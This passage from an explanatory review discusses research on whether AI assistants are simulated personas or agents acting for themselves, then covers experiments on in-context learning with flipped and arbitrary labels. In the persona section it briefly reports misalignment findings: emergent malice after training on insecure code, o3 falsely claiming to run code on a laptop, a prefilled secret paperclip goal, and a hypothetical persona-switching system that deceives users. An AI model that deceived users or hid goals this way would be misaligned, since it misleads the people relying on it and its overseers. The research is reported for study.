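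p(a | training) ∝ p(a) × p(y₁ | x₁, a) × … × p(y_n | x_n, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The result is still a distribution, so the prompt in a new conversation can update it again:

p(a | training, prompt) ∝ p(a | training) × p(prompt | a)

On this account, post-training and prompting work in a similar way, but post-training supplies far more evidence and its effect persists across conversations. A short system prompt can therefore easily adjust the Assistant's tone but would be unlikely to reverse a trait that thousands of training examples support.

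Under the theory, post-training can still teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a software tool, which no character in the training text could have known. The theory also doesn't require the Assistant to be the same in every context, or the model to stay in character.

"Selection" is also an imprecise word here, because the training text contained no Assistant for developers to pick. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. If so, those fragments may have given the Assistant values that its developers never intended. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) interprets the theory as making the Assistant a privileged persona, which gets most of the weight while the other personas remain available.

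### Evidence for the persona account

Some evidence comes from how models generalize. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the 19th century, so the training was evidence about the speaker as well as about birds. A model that had learned only a habit about birds wouldn't have changed its answers to other questions.

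Statements about a character can have a similar effect. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of this.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The persona selection model* objects that most of these explanations came after the results and would have fit the opposite results just as well. The objection focuses on the finding that training on insecure code can make a model express malice in unrelated conversations. Most insecure code comes from careless rather than malicious programmers, so the theory could also have "predicted" that the model would stay friendly. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples inserted flaws for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice than carelessness.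 The commenter disagreed, but conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away.

The base rate matters less when there are many examples. If one in 1,000 such programmers is malicious, and each example is 10% more probable from a malicious programmer, then after 73 independent examples the odds that the programmer is malicious are about even. But nobody has measured that 10%, and if the figure were zero, no number of examples would help. The commenter is therefore right that surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

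Evidence from the behaviour of assistants is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues think the models are drawing on human characters. That explanation is plausible for the laptop claim, but "our ancestors" is so common in writing about evolution that a model could produce the phrase without simulating anyone in particular.

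They also describe an example in which a reply from Claude Opus 4 was prefilled with a thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is unlikely to have taught it this goal, which is a standard example in stories about dangerous AI. The prefill had already established that the speaker had a secret goal, so the example shows how a model fills in details of a character it has been given. It isn't evidence that the Assistant normally has such a goal.

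The best evidence comes from models' activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks these into simpler features, so researchers can see which texts activate each feature. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the model fails to disclose information it has and when it processes stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. Lu and colleagues found a direction in several models' activations, the "Assistant Axis", that corresponds to how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans.

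Post-training could easily have built the Assistant from representations unrelated to any character in the training text, instead of reusing ones from pre-training. But Marks and colleagues caution that reused representations may be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Reuse is also compatible with the view that the model acts for itself, since such a model might still use concepts of honesty and secrecy that it learned from stories.

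### How much the Assistant explains

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, which summarizes a longer post, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave. It expresses less confidence that personas explain all of this behavior, or that they will explain as much when post-training is longer and more intensive.

Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities. In the operating system view, at one extreme, the model is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant, and any goals belong to the character. In the shoggoth view, at the other extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. In the router view, which is in between, a simple mechanism switches between personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

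Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies. Or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question, so neither persona lies, but the system as a whole deceives the user. Studying the personas' honesty wouldn't reveal this deception.

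Text that models write outside the chat format is evidence against the shoggoth view, which holds that the model has its own agenda behind the assistant character. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without any markers for a user or an assistant, it treated the line as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata, as a base model might. If the model had a strong agenda of its own, one might expect some sign of it in this output.

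Other results count against the idea that an assistant is purely a predictor. In one test, the user's turn said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks and broke off just before the result. One task was a probability problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and the other a request to help poison a water supply. The model completed the user's turn with the side that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually gave both sides about even chances. The preference therefore affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice.

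Marks and colleagues suggest that this could be "persona leakage", meaning that post-training raised the weight of the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes. They also say the model itself might have acquired the preferences. They don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues explain such mistakes by comparing the model to an actor whose contradictory stage directions prevent a convincing performance. This may well be right, but it makes the theory that the assistant plays a character harder to refute, because human-like behaviour supports the theory and unhuman behaviour can count as a failed attempt.

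Another commenter on LessWrong expects the distinction between the model and the Assistant to break down as reinforcement learning scales up, because the model will no longer be just a text predictor. Someone replied that power-seeking, for example, could come from the persona or from the model, and that it is hard to tell which.

### The case that the model acts

During pre-training, a model predicts text that already exists, and its predictions never affect what it reads next. When it writes a reply, each token it generates becomes part of its next input. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that post-training could teach a model to use this difference. Developers usually train the model to produce only the Assistant's turns, and they may choose replies for their quality or success instead of their probability. The model might then move from simulating a character to what Asvin G. and Lindsey call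 enaction, in which it recognizes that it is producing the text and that its output will shape what comes next. If so, it should be more certain when continuing its own text and plan further ahead.

They measured certainty by the entropy of the next token, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). They report that entropy is three to four times lower when a post-trained model processes its own output than when it processes other text. The contrast was largest for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. These values are equivalent to choosing among about 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively.

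That comparison exaggerates the effect of authorship because chat replies and web pages have different content, and only the replies had chat formatting. In a better-controlled test, the researchers collected answers to the same 20 questions from Llama and four other assistants, including Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. They gave Llama all the answers in three formats: as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was widest in the Assistant's turn. The base version of Llama showed no clear difference in entropy across the same texts.

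The researchers tested all five models on one another's answers, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This is the strongest result in the study because it counts against the possibility that Llama's answers are simply easier to predict, which would have given every model low entropy on them.

The drop in entropy on a model's own text is much smaller than the comparison with web text implies. For models with about 70 billion parameters, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers than on other models' answers, so they had roughly 10% to 50% more effective options per token on other models' text. The gap was smaller in smaller models and about zero at 2 billion parameters. Small assistants can therefore be confident in the Assistant's turn whether they or another model wrote the text.

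### When the effect appears in training

The open 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 has published versions from each stage of training, which show when the effect appeared. The base version had essentially no advantage on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning (the instruction-tuning stage), the advantage appeared only in the Assistant's turn, and in the other two formats the model had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text. After preference training, the advantage extended to all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened it.

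This sequence fits poorly with the strongest version of the enaction argument. Supervised fine-tuning still trains a model to predict existing text, so at that stage the model gets no feedback from its own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey acknowledge that training on a model's own output isn't necessary for the effect. Extensive practice at predicting one character might be enough, which the persona account would easily explain. That account less readily explains the spread to other formats, unless the Assistant's traits leak into them.

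The researchers also looked for a mechanism. The surprise of a token, S, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When a model draws its own tokens at a temperature of 1, the average surprise equals the entropy H. They added tokens of varying surprise to a text and measured how much the entropy of the next prediction changed. The result was roughly a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

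Here, a is the model's sensitivity to unexpected tokens, and β is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. A β of −0.3 means that such a token lowers the entropy by 30%. The sensitivity was similar for base and post-trained models, but β was strongly negative at the start of a chat reply and close to zero on web text. Adding an internal "surprise" direction to the activations raised or lowered the output entropy, so the link appears to be causal.

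A feedback loop could produce much of the effect. Post-training makes the Assistant's replies more predictable, and predictable tokens make the model more certain about the next one. The base model already has part of this loop, because its entropy falls over the course of a text when it samples at a low temperature. The model would not need to represent itself as the author for the loop to work.

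### Plans and mismatched openings

The open-ended prompts that showed how few topics an assistant's replies cover also provide evidence for planning. Asvin G. and Lindsey think the model chooses a topic before writing its first token. They tested this by starting its reply on a topic it might not have chosen.

For example, they took the opening "Haggis is" from the assistant's own reply to "Describe haggis" and used it to start replies to both that prompt and "Think of a food". With the second prompt, they were testing whether the model's own words would disrupt a different plan. The assistant's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after "Think of a food", and the same pattern appeared in all eight domains they tested. The base model showed the reverse pattern.

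This fits the idea that the opening conflicts with an earlier plan. But the prompts also differ in how well they match the opening, because only one mentions haggis. The reversal in the base model makes that difference less likely to explain the whole effect. The researchers suggest that the opening narrows the base model's otherwise open choice of topic. Both conditions had the same opening, however, so this narrowing doesn't really explain why entropy was lower after the vaguer prompt.

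In a further experiment that bears more directly on plans, the researchers told Llama that someone might have written the start of its reply and asked it to judge whether this had happened. When the reply did have such a prefill, the model gave this a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five domains. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for "Think of a food" with those for the prompt that asked about haggis, leaving the reply unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the five domains. The model seems to compare the reply with an intention it stored while reading the user's prompt.

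This comparison didn't use the surprise directions that influence entropy, so a model's ability to report a prefill is at least partly separate from the rise in its uncertainty after a prefill. Neither amounts to a general sense of authorship. The tests also used simple questions and models much less capable than the best current ones.

### What happens when a prompt assigns an unusual role

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to be a dragon. If the model simulates characters, the prompt should shift probability from the Assistant to the dragon and make the dragon's lines easy to predict. Traces of the Assistant should fade as the prompt provides more evidence for the dragon. If post-training has instead tied the model's sense of agency to the Assistant, the dragon should remain a role that the Assistant performs. The model's predictions should then be somewhat more uncertain, and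 the Assistant should still affect how the model processes the text.

Role prompts clearly affect what a model writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a simple classifier that identified which of 43 assigned personas had produced a text 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. The classifier relied on words and short strings of characters, so some of its success may come from topics in the persona descriptions. A model would be expected to write about topics that suit its assigned persona whether it plays a character or acts for itself, so this effect doesn't favor either view.

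Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama write text under one of eight personas, then measured its entropy as it read the text under the same persona or another. Entropy was lower when the personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. When they told five models to be a pirate, each still had the lowest entropy on its own pirate text. The effect is therefore strongest for the Assistant but not limited to it. The persona account can also explain why it is strongest there, because developers train the Assistant far more than a pirate persona.

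The follow-up paper *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written a series of one-sentence news summaries. In its default Assistant persona, the model answered "Me" with a probability of about 0.85 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. But the probability was 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It was also confident that it had written the base model's summaries. The same weights wrote the librarian's and pirate's summaries, so the answers seem to depend more on resemblance to the Assistant than on actual authorship.

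The Assistant still mattered when the model had an unusual role, such as pirate or dragon. The best predictor of a "Me" answer was the entropy of the text under the Assistant minus its entropy under the role. G. also tried 22 other personas as the reference point, and the Assistant was among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive roles. The model may be comparing two hypotheses, that its current character wrote the text or that the Assistant did. This would make the judgment Bayesian while giving the Assistant a special status, which fits either view. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, and the resulting rule predicted a new role's answers only moderately well (a correlation of 0.47).

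G. also finds that the base model was a poor reference point for personas similar to the Assistant, and treats this as a failed prediction of the simulator account. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model could simulate characters without judging each one's authorship against the average of all the others.

Another of G.'s experiments shows the effect of conditioning more directly. Llama answered a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then read each answer under either the original role prompt or a prompt that called it a helpful assistant. With the assistant prompt, its average surprise was two to three times higher over the first 20 tokens, but the gap had narrowed by token 80 because the text provided the evidence about the speaker that the prompt had left out. A model that acts as the Assistant could read other people's text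 in the same way, so this result also fits both views.

### Results that could separate the views

The question is hard partly because a network receives the same tokens whether it wrote them or someone pasted them in, and identical prompts produce identical output distributions. The model can therefore only recognize its own text by inferring authorship from it, and "I wrote this" could be another latent concept to which the model assigns a probability alongside the alternatives. A useful test has to measure what training taught the model to do with that inference.

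Asvin G. and Lindsey's results don't separate authorship from predictability. Researchers could do so by comparing a model's own passages with passages by other writers that the model predicts equally well, on the same topics and in the same format. If entropy were still lower after the model's own passages, the surprise loop couldn't be the whole explanation. If the difference disappeared, there would be little reason to think that recognizing authorship contributed to the original effect.

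Developers could separate the effects of practice and feedback by training two copies of a base model. They would train one to predict a set of pirate replies and reward the other for pirate replies it generated itself, while matching the amount of text and how predictable it became. The persona account predicts that both copies would treat the pirate as the new default. If the second copy did so more strongly, that would support the idea that experience of acting matters. The OLMo results suggest that practice alone can produce some of the effect, but they can't show how much feedback adds because OLMo's training stages used different data and came one after another.

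The coin-flip test could also help if researchers varied how much of the prompt establishes a character who would welcome the harmful task. Leakage from the Assistant should fade as the evidence for that character grows, but a preference of the model's own should persist, even in the character's lines and after the model has adopted the character's other traits.

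## Do examples point to a known task or teach a new one?

Demonstrations in a prompt change what a language model writes, and they may do so by identifying a task it already knows or by teaching it a new one. Both explanations predict the same answers when the demonstrations are correct, so many tests since 2022 have used demonstrations with altered labels.

### One sentiment task with four sets of labels

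Suppose a prompt contains four labeled film reviews, followed by a fifth, "The acting is superb", which the model has to label. The first and third reviews praise a film, and the second and fourth complain about one.

| Labels | Praise | Complaint | Praise | Complaint | Answer if the model only recognises the task | Answer if it only learns from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | negative | positive | positive |
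| Random | positive | positive | negative | negative | positive | no preference |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | foo | bar | no preference | foo |

A model that only recognises the task needs the examples to show that these are film reviews and that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative". It can then classify the fifth review using what it learned in training, so wrong labels don't affect its answer. But "foo" and "bar" have no connection to sentiment, so it would have to guess between them. A model that only learns from the labels would do equally well with any consistent labels, including reversed ones, but it couldn't learn the task from random labels.

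In the flipped condition, researchers usually score the answers against the true sentiment. A model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its usual accuracy, and one that always reverses its answers scores close to 0%. A score of 50% means the model is guessing or following each rule about half the time.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared correct labels with random ones in prompts with 16 demonstrations. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but tested the two largest models on only six. The six models ranged from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and the researchers count them as 12 because they ran each in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, while the channel method compares the probabilities of the input given each label.

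Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In three of four settings, examples with only wrong labels still gave 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct ones. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, performance fell by almost 10%.

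Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. With the direct method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations that listed only the inputs or only the labels were about as useful as none, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to format both. The model already learned the connection between reviews and sentiment in training.

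*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) replied that averages over many datasets had hidden large effects. Its authors fitted a straight line to the results:

y = β₀ + β₁s

Here y is accuracy, s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels, and β₁ is the sensitivity to labels. Across 17 classification datasets, the sensitivity was 0.309, so going from all correct to all wrong labels would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Random labels on a two-answer task, where half are correct by chance, would lower it by about 15 points.

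The sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a hate speech dataset. It was lowest on tasks where the model did little better than chance even with correct labels, and so had little accuracy to lose. The choice of method also explains part of the disagreement with Min and colleagues, because the channel method is less sensitive to labels than the direct one. When one label is much more common than another in a dataset, corrupting the labels also changes how often each appears, which could itself affect the answers. But when the researchers balanced the labels in such datasets, the average sensitivity was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 0.308 for GPT-J.

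Accuracy can also miss the effect of random labels, because a model whose probability for the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.6 still ranks that answer first. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured the probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. For Llama-2-70B, random labels lowered the log probability of the correct answer on all nine tasks. On film reviews it fell by 0.51 on average, so the probability of the correct answer was typically lower by a factor of about 1.7. For the Falcon models, random labels also raised the entropy of the answers, whereas correct demonstrations lowered it. So demonstrations narrow the output partly through how they pair inputs with labels.

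Kossen and colleagues also point out that random labels have a larger effect when there are more demonstrations or the model is larger. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters. Their result was probably right for those conditions, but it doesn't show that models generally ignore the labels.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

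Random labels follow no rule, so they can't show whether a model could learn a new one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this with flipped labels on six two-answer tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label. Small models mostly kept giving the true answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. If it could still tell the categories apart 90.3% of the time, it must have applied the reversed rule to about 84% of the test items. The original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance.

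The researchers also compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model rely more on the labels' usual meanings. But it doesn't always prevent a reversal, since text-davinci-002 reversed its answers despite being instruction-tuned.

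When the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance. Instruction tuning made models worse at reversing old labels but better at learning new ones, raising the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy with the new labels by 9.6 points. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues from theory that size matters because small models rely on the most important features of the input, while large ones use more features, making them more responsive to demonstrations and more easily distracted by noise.

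Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used these conditions to measure the two proposed abilities separately. They call the first task recognition and define it by an equation:

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

On the left, the model receives the test input x and the demonstrations as input-label pairs. On the right, it receives the same inputs and labels without the pairing. If the two sides are equal, the pairing has no effect. The second ability, task learning, is using the pairing to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels.

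They measured recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. Because even "0" is slightly associated with negative reviews, they randomly reassigned the numbers to categories for every prompt. They tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 datasets. With random labels, even models with 350 million parameters beat chance, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT, but accuracy barely rose with more parameters or demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose with both, and the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with normal labels.

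The largest GPT-3 could therefore learn that 1 means "positive", but in tests by Wei and colleagues it couldn't learn that "negative" means "positive". It seems that the model could learn a new mapping but not override an established one. Kossen and colleagues similarly found that when the labels contradicted what models had learned in training, accuracy stopped improving before the models fully adopted the reversed labels. Adding instructions to the prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

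They also ran a test on data the models could not have seen in training. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other and asked Llama-2 models to identify the writer of each one. Accuracy was well above chance and rose with more demonstrations. The models may have learned the general task of identifying authors in training, but they could have learned these two people's writing styles only from the prompt.

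Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognize a known task and to learn a new one from examples compete during pre-training, and that in-context learning worked less well where the competition was stronger.

### The same tests on newer models

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the labels were correct and 47.4% when they were flipped, so with flipped labels it consistently followed neither the usual rule nor the reversed one. The paper concludes that demonstrations can't override the meanings of labels in models of this size.

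The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Every prompt began with an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, so the flipped demonstrations contradicted the instruction as well as the model's training. Accuracy was also still falling as flipped demonstrations were added. One lowered it by 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, and eight lowered it by more than 40. A score near 50% would be expected at the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, and Wei and colleagues had used 32 demonstrations for such tasks.

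A reversal does seem possible with more demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues, whose main model is also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reassigned the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news. The model followed the new assignment, but it needed substantially more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improve on flipped-label tasks with more demonstrations. Some of these are state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. However, an improvement is weaker evidence than a reversal, because a model that goes from 10% to 50% agreement with the flipped labels may still be answering at random.

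In one of Krishna Kumar's tasks, Llama had to judge whether two questions were duplicates. Its accuracy was 40.6% with no demonstrations, 71.6% with demonstrations whose labels were flipped, and 78.4% with correctly labeled ones. Even wrong labels apparently helped Llama recognize the task, though correct labels helped more.

All these models are small by 2026 standards. The flipped-label results for very large models come from systems from 2023 or earlier, so they may not hold for the best current assistants, which have had much more post-training.

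If correct demonstrations only identify the task, adding more should stop helping once the task is clear. Min and colleagues did find little improvement beyond eight demonstrations. But *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving on nine of ten datasets, by roughly the same amount each time the number of demonstrations doubled. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved less steadily. Continued improvement fits the learning view better, although some tasks may take many demonstrations to identify precisely.

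### How a network could copy a pattern

The mechanisms researchers have proposed don't divide neatly between the two views. Most involve attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Suppose the name "Zorvan Kell" appears in a prompt and "Zorvan" appears again later. An earlier head has already stored, at the position of "Kell", the information that the preceding token was "Zorvan". At the second "Zorvan", the induction head uses this information to attend strongly to "Kell" and raise its probability as the next token. This works even for a name that never appeared in training.

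In the sentiment prompt, a label follows every earlier "Label:", so simple copying would make both label words likely after the final "Label:". To choose the label that suits the new review, a head would also have to give more weight to labels whose reviews resemble it in meaning. With "foo" and "bar", this weighting would produce the right answer. With flipped labels, it would favour "negative", while what the network already knows about praise would favour "positive". A balance between the two could explain why small models score at chance, though the scores alone don't prove this.

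### How a network could summarise a task

Other researchers look for a summary of the demonstrations in the network's activations. They run a model on several demonstrations, such as English words with their French translations, and record the activations at the final token before the answer. They then insert these activations into a run on a new word with no demonstrations. If the model translates the word, the recorded activations, called a task vector, must have contained enough information to specify the task. Researchers build a similar summary, called a function vector, from the outputs of selected attention heads. The procedure resembles activation steering, except that the added direction represents a task instead of a persona.

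A short vector that triggers translation looks like a pointer to an ability the network already has, since the vector is unlikely to contain a French dictionary. But a vector could also store something new, such as which of two arbitrary labels means "positive".

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that different attention heads handle task recognition and task learning. Recognition heads move the model's activations into the region that corresponds to the task's labels, so the model answers "positive" or "negative" and not some other word. Learning heads then rotate the activations within that region towards the correct label. Disabling the recognition heads stopped the models from recognising the task, while disabling the learning heads mainly made them choose the wrong label more often.

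The study counts both induction heads and task vectors as forms of recognition. This makes sense for induction heads if they help with classification mainly by making the label words likely, though it may seem odd because they can also copy a completely new name.

### How attention could imitate gradient descent

Gradient descent trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce error. According to theories from 2022 and 2023, attention can achieve the same result as one such adjustment without changing any weights.

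The simplest case is a linear rule that predicts a label y from an input x as w·x, where w is a list of weights. With demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_n, y_n), the squared error is

½ Σ (y_i − w·x_i)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for a new input x is then

w·x = η Σ y_i (x_i·x)

This prediction is a sum of the labels in the demonstrations, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. A simplified attention head, without the softmax, computes this kind of sum, so one such layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent.

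In the sentiment example, we can write praise as +1 and complaint as −1, and use the same numbers for the labels "positive" and "negative". With correct labels, the prediction for a new review that contains praise is 4η, which is positive. With flipped labels, it is −4η. With the random labels in the table above, the four terms cancel and the prediction is 0. All three results match the learning view.

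Real models still do well when the examples have random labels, so learning from the examples by gradient descent cannot be everything they do. If the weights w start from values that reflect earlier training instead of zero, the examples adjust an existing rule, and the mechanism combines recognizing a known task with learning a new one. The best evidence for gradient descent also comes from small transformers trained on simple numerical problems, while real models use softmax attention and have many layers that do other things.

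Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general equivalence. Demonstrations have the same effect on a transformer's computation as a small change to the weights of the layer that follows attention. The basic idea takes one line of algebra. Let a be the output of attention without the demonstrations, a + d the output with them, and W the weight matrix that multiplies this output. Then

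W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²) a

The expression in brackets is W plus a correction that depends on the demonstrations. Applying these new weights to the attention output without demonstrations gives the same result as applying W to the attention output with them. This identity holds for any text that changes the attention output, including random labels or an irrelevant paragraph. It shows that a prompt can act like a change of weights, but not that the change improves performance on a task.

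### When the demonstrations fit two rules

Correct and consistent demonstrations can still fit more than one task. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 positive film reviews labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews to find out which rule it was using.

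The demonstrations supported both rules equally, so GPT-3 followed its existing bias, classifying 92.4% of the test inputs by sentiment and 7.6% by topic. A few words in the prompt were enough to override this bias. With the instruction "Classify based on the topic", GPT-3 used the topic 98.9% of the time, and with the labels changed from 1 and 0 to "movie" and "food", it did so 99.5% of the time.

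The preferences were harder to overcome in other cases. Si and colleagues used pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, and chose them so that another feature predicted the label equally well. When that feature was the type of text (government documents or fiction), text-davinci-002 used it 28.7% of the time. Naming the labels after the text types raised this to 95.5%. But when the feature was the length of the second sentence, naming the labels "short" and "long" lowered its use from 27.3% to 22.8%.

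The researchers also replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with ones that fit only the less usual rule. A conventional learner would switch to that rule, because only it now fit every demonstration. Averaged over the datasets, text-davinci-002 used it 51.6% of the time, up from 30.5%. Instructing the model to use the less usual rule worked slightly better, at 54.7%, and explaining the reason for each label worked best, at 64.3%. For the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, the instruction didn't help, while the new demonstrations added 18.6 points.

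So a user who wants an unusual rule should probably state it as well as giving examples. Adding more examples wouldn't help if they also fit a more common rule.

### Order and format

Kossen and colleagues changed the labelling rule partway through a prompt to test whether models give each demonstration equal weight, which would make the order of the demonstrations irrelevant. The models relied more on the demonstrations closest to the question.

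The effect could be large even if the influence of each demonstration faded slowly. Suppose each one counts 90% as much as the one after it. If 20 demonstrations of an old rule are followed by 10 of a new rule, the later ones have about twice the total weight of the earlier ones. The real rate probably depends on the model and the task.

Models also tend to repeat the label that appears most often in the demonstrations and to prefer words that were common in training. A prompt that ends with three positive reviews might therefore push the next answer towards "positive" for reasons unrelated to the review being classified. One remedy is calibration, which estimates this bias and adjusts the model's output probabilities to correct for it. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, calibration generally raised accuracy with correct labels and made the models less sensitive to wrong ones.

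Formatting affects both recognition and learning. A familiar layout helps the model recognize a list of classified examples, and consistent markers such as "Review:" and "Label:" show which label belongs to which input. Pan and colleagues found that models learned arbitrary numbers and letters as labels more easily than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because these are more common as labels in ordinary text. A more detailed task description reduced the effect of wrong labels, presumably because the model depended less on the demonstrations to work out what to do.

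### Evidence and the meaning of "learning"

Experiments have settled some of the factual dispute. Models do use the pairing of inputs with labels, and they can learn from it a mapping that was not in their training data. Training also gives them strong tendencies that a handful of demonstrations often fails to overcome. Experiments have not yet established how many demonstrations it takes to reverse a familiar label in a large current assistant.

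Whether examples teach a model a new task depends partly on what counts as learning. Min and colleagues distinguish a strict sense, in which the model has to capture the relation between inputs and labels, from a broad sense that includes adapting to the format and the possible answers. They argue that the models they tested learned only in the broad sense.

Even the strict sense leaves room for disagreement. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. The web has many lists, forms and games that define their own codes, so a model could already know how to sort texts by sentiment using whatever labels a list provides. "Foo" and "bar" would then only be the labels for a task it already knew. Similarly, a model that identifies the writer of a private message might be applying a familiar task to new details. One should expect the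 same answer from the model whether one calls this learning or recognition.

The distinction would matter for a rule that a model could not put together from anything familiar. Xie and colleagues' small networks failed on concepts absent from their training data, as the recognition view predicts. If a large model succeeded on an equally unfamiliar rule, that would be much better evidence of learning than success with "foo" and "bar". Such a rule is hard to find because researchers would have to show that nothing similar appears in a training set that covers much of the web.

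## When more detail narrows the output, and when it does not

A more specific prompt does not always get a narrower answer or a better one, although people who give advice on prompting often claim both.

Information theory supports a weaker version of the claim that more detail narrows the output. Suppose the replies to a vague prompt are a mixture of the replies to every more detailed version of it, weighted by how likely each version is. With the same weights, the average entropy of the replies to the detailed versions can't exceed the entropy of the replies to the vague prompt. But a particular detail can still raise the entropy. Suppose an assistant, when asked for a holiday destination, names Japan 90% of the time and each of ten other countries 1% of the time. The effective number of destinations (the exponential of the entropy) is about 1.7. Adding "in Japan" reduces it to 1, while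 adding "not Japan" raises it to 10 if the model keeps the other countries in proportion. Both additions rule out acceptable answers, so both make the prompt more specific.

Real models may not meet the mixture condition either. An assistant can have a usual answer to a vague request that doesn't reflect what its users would have specified.

### Added detail compared with post-training

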